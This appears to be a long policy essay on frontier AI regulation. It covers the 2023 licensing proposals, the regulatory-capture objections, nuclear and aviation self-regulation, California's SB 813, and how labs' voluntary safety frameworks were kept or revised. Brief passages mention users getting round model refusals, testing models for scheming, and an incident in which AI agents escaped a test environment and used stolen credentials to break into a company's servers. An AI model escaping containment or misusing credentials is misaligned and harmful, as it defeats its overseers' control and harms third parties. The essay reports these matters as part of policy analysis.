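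On 25 July the head of Anthropic testified to the same subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped AI's risks by how soon they might arise. He said that bias, misinformation and privacy were already problems, while existential risk was real but too distant and abstract to legislate for directly. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the following two or three years, when models might help many more people carry out a biological attack. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied this risk for six months and found that existing models could fill in some of the hard steps, though incompletely and unreliably.

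Amodei proposed safety tests rather than a licensing agency. New models would have to pass them during training and again before release, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, would oversee the testing. This would put companies in much the same position as needing a licence, because they couldn't release a model until it passed a government test. Amodei also conceded that nobody yet knew how to test AI as well as cars or aeroplanes, and that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which "may be a necessary outcome". This admission went against Anthropic's commercial interest, although the slowdown would have applied to its rivals as well.

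### The fullest version of the proposal

The same month, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 authors (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), set out the case in detail. It begins by giving three reasons why the government can't simply regulate AI where people use it, in hospitals, banks or power stations.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers train it with more computation, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, have seemed to arrive suddenly, though some researchers dispute this. Users also find new abilities after release. For example, they found that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, which a hospital regulator would not have been looking for.

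Safeguards are also unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Developers often can't tell from a request whether it is harmful, because a paragraph of persuasive text may be an advertisement or propaganda.

The last is that models spread. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its parameters online, in breach of Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later work found that models made this way didn't match ChatGPT. Rules on how banks and hospitals use AI do little to stop criminals who download a model.

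The proposed remedy has three parts. Developers, academics, ethicists and consumer representatives would together write safety standards that could later become law. Registration, reporting and whistleblower protection would let the government know what developers were building. To enforce the standards, the government could start with voluntary certification, then give a regulator the power to fine developers, and finally require licences.

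A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. But a thief can steal a model before its release, and a company can use one internally without selling it. The paper therefore also considers a licence to develop a model, like the special certificate that American law requires for testing an experimental aircraft. It reserves licensing for the riskiest activities and says it could be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

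The paper acknowledges that regulators who know less than the industry may be captured by it, that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and that governments could abuse their control over AI. To guard against capture, it suggests independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and waiting periods before officials take jobs with companies they regulated.

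Nine of the paper's 24 authors, including three of the six lead authors, had ties to AI developers and so a stake in the outcome. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI among their affiliations, and Yonadav Shavit had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho were at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at the research arm of Cohere, which also trains language models. OpenAI had also thanked Leung and Brundage for helping with its May post, so the two documents were hardly independent. The other authors came mostly from universities and research institutes, and the paper states that not all of its authors endorsed every claim. Despite these ties, the paper warns about regulatory capture as bluntly as many critics do.

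### The capture objection

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, cast the large AI companies as Yandle's bootleggers, much as R Street did. That July, Fortune (2023) reported a podcast interview in which Andreessen said the companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" and a barrier so high that anyone in the business would need "fleets of lawyers". But in an essay quoted at buchman.co.il, he argued that they should be allowed to build AI as fast as they could, provided they got no protection from competitors. He also had money in start-ups, so he was no more disinterested than Altman.

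Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and, according to Business Insider, taught Altman at Stanford, made the charge in October 2023. He said that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were spreading fear of extinction for that reason, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI To Scare Up Profits*. Ng feared that this would lead to laws such as licensing requirements, as Best of AI's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are lying about the risks* (2023) reported. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis on social media of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was releasing its models with open weights, so it stood to lose more from licensing than most companies.

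Altman's proposal doesn't fit the crudest form of this charge, because he asked the senators to spare start-ups and open-source projects, and OpenAI repeated the exemption in writing. But small companies with no hope of building a frontier model did not threaten OpenAI. A serious rival would eventually have to cross the threshold, and would then need permission from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design. Stigler's point about control over entry applies above the threshold, even if the law exempts everyone below it.

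A strict licence could also rule out open-weight models above the threshold, however rich or careful the developer was. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly if it turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI can do this because customers use its models on OpenAI's computers, but once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it.

Defenders of open weights say that restricting their release would sacrifice cheap access, outside research and a check on the power of a few companies. Anderljung and colleagues accept all of these benefits and call open release "an important public good". They would restrict it only for frontier models, until developers can show that release is safe. The dispute is about how dangerous a given model is and who has to prove it. If the model can't do much harm, the restriction mainly protects companies that sell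 access to closed models. But developers can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, which is a serious defect if the model could help someone start an epidemic.

### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

The fleets of lawyers Andreessen mentions are a fixed cost, which a company pays whatever its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $5 million a year in tests, audits and legal work. That is 0.05% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for a firm with $10 million. If both firms made a profit of a fifth of their revenue before paying for the licence, the large firm's profit would fall from $2 billion to $1.995 billion, while the small firm's $2 million profit would become a $3 million loss. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, but the government would have to pay all but $5,000 of the small firm's bill to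 reduce its burden to 0.05% of revenue.

A revenue threshold works better. If the law applies only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, small firms pay nothing. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a start-up with billions from investors can train a frontier model before it has sold anything.

A compute threshold avoids that problem. Anderljung and colleagues give 10²⁶ operations as an example, and point out that anyone who can pay for that much computation can probably pay for compliance too. If a training run of that size costs $100 million, the firm with $10 million in revenue can't afford one, so it is exempt.

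The trouble starts when training gets cheaper. Amodei told the Senate that algorithms were becoming roughly twice as efficient every year, which means that developers can get the same result with half the operations. Suppose the price of each operation also halves every year:

| Years after the law | Operations needed to match the first licensed model | Cost of matching it | Cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations |
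|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | $6.25 million | $25 million |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10²⁴ | about $390,000 | $6.25 million |

After four years, anyone with $390,000 can train a model as capable as the first licensed one and stay far below the threshold, so the law has begun to miss models it was written to cover. It has also begun to burden firms it was meant to spare, because the small firm can now raise $6.25 million for a training run at the threshold and would then owe another $5 million for the licence.

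Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the first problem and suggested a threshold that falls by formula. In the example, it would reach 6.25 × 10²⁴ operations after four years, so the $390,000 model would need a licence again. But the licence would then cost nearly 13 times as much as the training. A higher threshold would exempt the small firm but also exempt more dangerous models. There may be less need to keep covering old capabilities if defences improve, for instance if companies that make DNA to order learn to screen out pathogens. If millions of people could one day train such models, Anderljung and colleagues think regulating their use and defending against it might work better than regulating developers.

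This arithmetic doesn't show why a company asked for licensing. An honest safety agency and one captured by industry could both charge $5 million, which would ruin the small firm in either case. The agencies would differ in whether their tests found dangerous models and whether they cut the cost when they could do so safely.

### Who framed the hearings

Altman testified at the first of six hearings on AI that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted the statements from all 15 hours of testimony into themes. Leach found that industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must stay ahead for the sake of American values.

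The senators often dropped the witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer but admitted that it couldn't yet. At the July hearing, Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed the pause in AI development that some experts had called for, saying it wasn't going to happen. Leach argues that such beliefs drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and environmental damage, and made limits on development seem futile or un-American. Even Altman's plea for small companies looks like a familiar tactic to Leach, since the largest technology companies buy start-ups or hire away their founders.

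The evidence that industry dominated is weaker than Leach suggests. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes only eight as purely from the tech industry. Counting everyone with a present or past tie to the industry raises the number to 13. Four of the 21 testified about journalism, three of them for media companies or their trade associations, and no trade union appears on the list. Leach also shows that witnesses and senators shared certain beliefs, but not that the senators got them from the witnesses. The largest estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the call for a pause.

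The licensing proposal fits poorly with Leach's conclusion that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit its developers' power. Altman agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business, and Amodei accepted that testing might slow the whole industry. Leach's analysis is more convincing about what participants took for granted. Hardly anyone at the May hearing asked whether companies should be building such systems at all, and a licensing agency would have left that question to people who mostly thought companies should build them.

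### What became of licensing

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law that would create an independent body to license AI developers. It named GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover, which went further than Altman had. Congress never passed such a law. President Biden's executive order that October required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and their safety tests, but they didn't need permission to train or release a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

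In March 2025 OpenAI instead proposed that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Altman returned to the Senate in May and called for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony, when he had wanted a federal agency to license and audit models.

Neither side of the argument about capture can easily explain the change. If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, it should have wanted them more in 2025, when it had more competitors. The same is true if it had wanted them because the most capable models were dangerous, since its own models had become far more capable. A simpler explanation is that Washington had turned against regulation and towards competition with China, which Altman had already raised as a worry in 2023. Timing may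 also have mattered, because Altman had asked for licences for future models, which he thought might be a long way off. Two years later those models were much closer, and a licensing law would have been much more likely to apply to OpenAI's next release.

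## How nuclear power and aviation shared rule-making with industry

The main argument for letting developers help write standards is that a licensing agency needs tests for models, and many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that train them. In 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce used this argument against a bill that would have created a seven-member commission on AI standards. It argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill, quotes the chamber's preference for established standards organisations, which can call on thousands of specialists.

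Supporters also expect such standards to keep up with the technology, since a committee of engineers can revise them without waiting for a legislature. But the chamber itself described these organisations as working "over many years" to reach consensus, and a frontier model can be out of date in months. Supporters also hope that companies will comply more willingly with rules they helped to write, because they know the reasons for the rules and that they are workable.

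On the other hand, a demanding standard costs companies money, so engineers who write one for their own employer have a conflict of interest even if they are honest. Competitors on a committee agree most easily on a standard they all meet already, which changes nothing. The people an accident would hurt are seldom on the committee, and voters can't remove its members. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) records an objection from three California advocacy groups that an earlier version of the bill would "privatize government regulatory authority".

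Nuclear power and aviation have both given companies a large part in their own supervision, with very different results.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants, although no law required them to.

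Utilities help write INPO's performance criteria and commit to meeting them, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO then sends inspectors to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other plants. They give the plant a numerical grade, which INPO does not publish, and brief the utility's chief executive. Ellis, a former head of INPO, puts chief executives' involvement first among five reasons INPO works. A plant manager can more easily delay responding to an inspector than to a chief executive who has just seen the plant's poor grade.

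Membership is voluntary, but a utility would find it hard to leave. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. He also credits the Price-Anderson Act, under which the owners of every reactor must contribute if one plant's accident costs more than its own insurance covers. Each utility therefore has a financial stake in how well the others run their plants. The mutual insurer that Trout proposes for AI developers would create a similar stake.

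The best-known description of this arrangement is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. He treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation and explains it by the risk the utilities shared, since another accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power everywhere. A utility that cut corners endangered the other utilities' business, so they had strong reason to put pressure on it.

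The NRC, which can fine a utility or shut its reactor, also backed them. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 1991 study by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and that the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC has since left some oversight of training to INPO. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

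INPO's effect on safety is hard to determine. The United States has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but the government also tightened its own rules after that accident, and a single accident is too few to estimate the earlier rate. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This is better evidence, although it measures reliability, which is related to safety but not the same.

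Much of the praise also comes from people with a stake in the matter. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify a plan for fewer federal inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017), a letter from an advocacy group that has long criticised the regulator, calls independent federal oversight the public's best and most reliable protection. Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether it is as strict as its members say.

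INPO is also having trouble recruiting newcomers. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined its scheme for suppliers. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings that better operation can bring. A former NRC official told Camacho that they tend to see INPO as more red tape. But Oklo, a start-up backed by Sam Altman, hoped to join in 2026.

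### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but lets manufacturers do much of the checking. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives judged on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met FAA rules. By 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the plans for new flight-control software called MCAS.

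Boeing needed MCAS because the MAX's engines, which were larger than the previous 737's and in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. The software corrected this by pushing the nose down automatically. It acted on readings from a single external sensor, although the aircraft had two of that type. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS malfunction, yet did not tell them that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume a pilot will react within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".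 Boeing did not report this to the FAA, and no rule required it to.

The authorised representatives should have kept the FAA informed about what was happening inside Boeing. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer certification and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly, but no one told the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate changes to the design.

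The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had worked out which switches to use. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

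The House staff blamed regulatory capture, among other causes. Their strongest evidence for it is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts several times at Boeing's request. In an internal survey, 43% of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. MCAS itself is a weaker example of capture, because the FAA's experts could hardly object to dangers they didn't know about. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so the process itself allowed the crashes, though a better-behaved company might have avoided them.

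Congress changed the process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, the agency approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and the law bars supervisors from interfering with those employees' work. Congress kept delegation, however. Two months after the act passed, the inspector general still judged these employees insufficiently independent, and 13 of the 14 changes it recommended were not due until the end of 2022 or later. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was recertifying the MAX. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), who had led the House investigation, were still complaining three years after the second crash that the FAA was reluctant to consider civil penalties.

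### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The nuclear utilities expected an accident at one of them to hurt them all. Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, had no such reason to worry about the MAX, since grounding one manufacturer's plane leaves the other's flying. Boeing was under heavy pressure to match Airbus's new A320neo, and the House staff found that Boeing put schedule and cost ahead of safety several times.

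AI developers are somewhere in between. As Trout noted, a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all. But they also compete for the same customers, whereas the utilities of 1979 mostly served separate territories and could admit mistakes to each other with little harm to themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI companies may also break antitrust law if they share safety information directly. The utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island frightened them, and waiting for a similar accident would be too late for AI developers if the first serious one could be an epidemic.

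AI developers in the United States face few outside sanctions. The NRC can close a nuclear reactor, and a reactor can't run without insurance. But Congress never passed the AI licensing law that Altman asked for in 2023, so regulators have no licence to revoke, and no law requires developers to insure against catastrophe. Legal power would not be enough by itself. The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but its managers often took Boeing's side, and it lacked the information that would have justified a refusal.

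The two histories differed most in how independent the inspectors were. The industry funds INPO, but no single plant employs its inspectors or can replace them with more lenient ones. Boeing's representatives worked for the company whose designs they were judging. Outside evaluators of AI models fall between the two. They don't work for the developer, but they usually need its permission to see anything important, and it may decline to invite them back. Trade groups opposing another California bill described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". One proposal is to place evaluators inside developers, much as bank examiners work inside large banks.

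Two further differences make INPO harder to copy. Its inspectors compare plants that have run for decades on familiar designs, while a frontier model may have abilities that nobody has tested. That makes a new model more like MCAS, a new feature that the FAA's guidance did not properly cover. Safety also often pays for itself at a nuclear plant, where an emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, but a developer saves no money by stopping its model from helping to make a pathogen.

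According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called in June 2026 for AI regulation like the FAA's, with mandatory tests by a qualified third party and power to block a release. Using a third party would avoid Boeing's arrangement, provided the developer couldn't pick a tester it expected to be lenient.

### Dean Ball's private regulators

Ball's 2025 framework is meant to draw on industry's expertise without giving industry control. A government commission would license private bodies, each with its own safety standards and methods of checking that developers meet them. A developer could choose one of these bodies, or none. If it met the body's standards and passed an audit every year, nobody could sue it in tort, the law of wrongful injury, over harm caused by other people misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully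 or with gross negligence. It would remain liable for its own use of a model, for instance if a system escaped from its computers and defrauded people.

Ball defends the legal shield by comparing AI to other basic technologies. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Ball argues that intelligence has even more uses than a telephone, so a developer held responsible for every foreseeable misuse would be responsible for almost anything people do. Without the shield, judges and juries who lack technical knowledge would write the first standards, case by case. The comparison is weaker for misuse that the developer could easily have prevented. A phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but a developer can train a model, though imperfectly, to refuse to help with a nerve agent.

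The liability shield does the most harm when a developer could afford to pay for the losses, because liability then gives it a good incentive to be careful, which the certifier's standards have to replace. That incentive is already weak when losses would far exceed the company's worth. Ball allows for a narrower shield that protects developers only when the damage is below some limit, such as $500 million.

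Having several private bodies is meant to keep costs down and encourage better inspection methods, including inspection by AI. Ball took much of this from a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. To keep the bodies independent, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from industry.

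### Shopping for the easiest certifier

One objection is that developers will choose the certifier with the weakest requirements. Certifiers need customers, so each has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals, and the shield would end up protecting companies that had done very little. INPO avoids this problem because utilities have no rival institute to choose.

Ball replies that a lax certifier would be dangerous to its own clients. If companies A and B both chose the most lenient certifier and B's model caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and A would lose its protection along with B. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that accepts careless clients. The scheme is meant to create by law something like the shared fate of the nuclear utilities.

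It works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that meeting a strict certifier's demands costs company A $300 million a year, meeting a lenient one's costs $100 million, and losing the shield would cost $2 billion. The lenient certifier saves A $200 million a year, so A should choose it unless the yearly chance of revocation is above 10%. If the commission acts only after a disaster, and the chance of one is 1% a year, A expects to lose only $20 million a year. It would lose even less if it could switch certifiers quickly.

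The commission would therefore have to find lax certifiers before anyone got hurt. Ball would give it power to investigate them and have it audit them periodically, but to judge whether a safety test is too easy, it would need much of the expertise that private bodies were supposed to supply. It would also have to be willing to revoke licences, which Ball admits is a blunt instrument. If most large developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the FAA was reluctant to consider penalties against even one company.

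### What California enacted

State senator Jerry McNerney brought a version of the idea to California as SB 813. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there. The March 2025 draft went much further than Ball's paper. If a model or application was certified when it injured someone, nobody could recover damages unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the system's developer.

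Little would have stopped a certifier from being lenient. It would have audited its own independence, and the state attorney general could not have changed its plans. The attorney general could have revoked its designation, but the analysts doubted that the office could monitor it and expected certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients. They also thought that public trust might be a sufficient reward for developers who earned certification.

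Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, but so did the Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The business groups' opposition is hard to explain with a simple theory of capture, since the bill offered their members near-immunity. The Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms, and both it and TechNet disliked the exclusion of industry from the new bodies. They may have valued helping to write the standards more than protection from lawsuits, though associations also oppose many bills in the hope of getting a better one.

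At the committee's request, McNerney replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could challenge. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the successive summaries, shows that this presumption was later removed too. The proposed standards commission was also dropped. The senate approved the final version by 37 votes to none, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

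*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) is a law that requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", private auditors that assess the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire one. If somebody sues, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court may, but need not, count it in the developer's favour. The agency must convene working groups to help identify suitable standards, and these must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

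Without the shield, both lenient and strict certificates are worth less to a developer, so few developers may bother to get one. Auditors may also take fees from the companies they assess. The law forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the client.

Compulsory audits would solve the shortage of customers. Illinois's legislature passed a bill in 2026 requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a draft federal bill would make them hire a licensed verifier twice a year. But a company that chooses its own auditor has a strong incentive to pick a lenient one. INPO's members can't choose who evaluates them, and a government could remove that choice from AI developers by assigning the auditors itself.

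## Developers' voluntary safety promises and how they were kept

In July 2023, while senators were discussing licensing, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House's request. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let internal and external testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their models, to protect the models' trained parameters ("weights") from theft, to share information about dangers with the government and one another, and to publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do.

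These promises required little of the companies at first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes the July text, which covered only models more powerful than any then on the market and so, like Altman's licensing plan, did not affect the companies' existing products. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept them. The companies said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

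In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for frontier AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical advice, some of it meant to help members keep their promises. Unlike INPO, the nuclear utilities' institute, it doesn't inspect or grade its members.

Developers made their most demanding promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that followed the one at Bletchley Park. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, each agreed to publish a safety framework defining which risks it considered intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit.

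### How a safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer first names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and sets a limit on it, called the capability threshold. Then it tests each new model. One method is to give two groups of novices the same laboratory problem, one group with the model and the other with only the internet. In a hypothetical test, 5 out of 50 novices succeed with only the internet and 20 out of 50 succeed with the model. This model would cross a threshold set at three times the internet-only success rate.

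When a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to apply safeguards it chose in advance. These might include filters that block questions about pathogens, and tighter security to prevent anyone from stealing the weights and running the model without the filters. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to hold the model back, or stop training it, until they are.

The tests are often the weak point, because once a model gets nearly every question right, they can't show how far past the threshold it is. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards. By August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research were no longer informative because scores were near the maximum, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for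 people in cybersecurity.

Frameworks also concentrated on a model's release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the most capable models are first used inside the company that built them, often for AI research. It proposed that developers test a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, before their own staff could use it. Safeguards that apply only at release would not have prevented an incident OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

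### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since the companies had promised things like "advancing privacy" without saying what would count as doing so.

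OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. One of the five indicators OpenAI missed was empowering its trust and safety teams.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insiders who might steal weights. But a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. The companies' next-lowest average, 34%, was for their promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for instance by offering rewards. This result is more damning, because companies have no good reason to hide a reward that only works if outsiders know about it.

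Some of the high scores are weak evidence that the promises had an effect. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies had no models that generate either and passed automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but doing so also helps them advertise. The study had no earlier scores to compare with, so it can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members were also the largest developers and had the most staff to write safety documents.

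Later grades were not much better. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, grades developers on a broader set of safety practices, and in 2025 it gave none of them higher than a C+.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. Except in an extreme emergency, the promise did not depend on what other companies did.

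Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, gave the company more freedom in how it tested models and chose safeguards. It also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same threshold without comparable ones. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered some thefts by sophisticated insiders. About a week later, the company applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

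In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause in version 3 of its policy. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay, but mainly when it believes it has a significant lead. It replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It can revise the policy at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

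Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful companies carried on. Whether this is true depends on how rivals respond. Suppose five developers each train a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). If one developer stops and the others don't change, the chance falls to 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴), a reduction of about a fifth. But if its customers and investors move to the other four, and those companies hurry so that their risk rises to 1.25% each, the total is again 4.9% (1 − 0.9875⁴). Nobody knows how much rivals would speed up, and a company deciding whether to stop has a financial interest in a high estimate.

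In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a long reply from Amodei, who defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. He also called Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that careful development is possible and so raises standards for everyone. As evidence of good faith, he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strong filters on biological questions, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

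The list is decent evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but it doesn't replace the promise. Outsiders could have held Anthropic to a pause it had committed to in advance, whereas Anthropic decides case by case which sacrifices to make.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, or to continue developing one that still rated "critical". In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the areas it tracked, although Altman had told the Senate that a model able to change people's beliefs might need a licence. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

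Google DeepMind added a similar condition in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A month later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't publish any details of the safety tests for weeks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied this.

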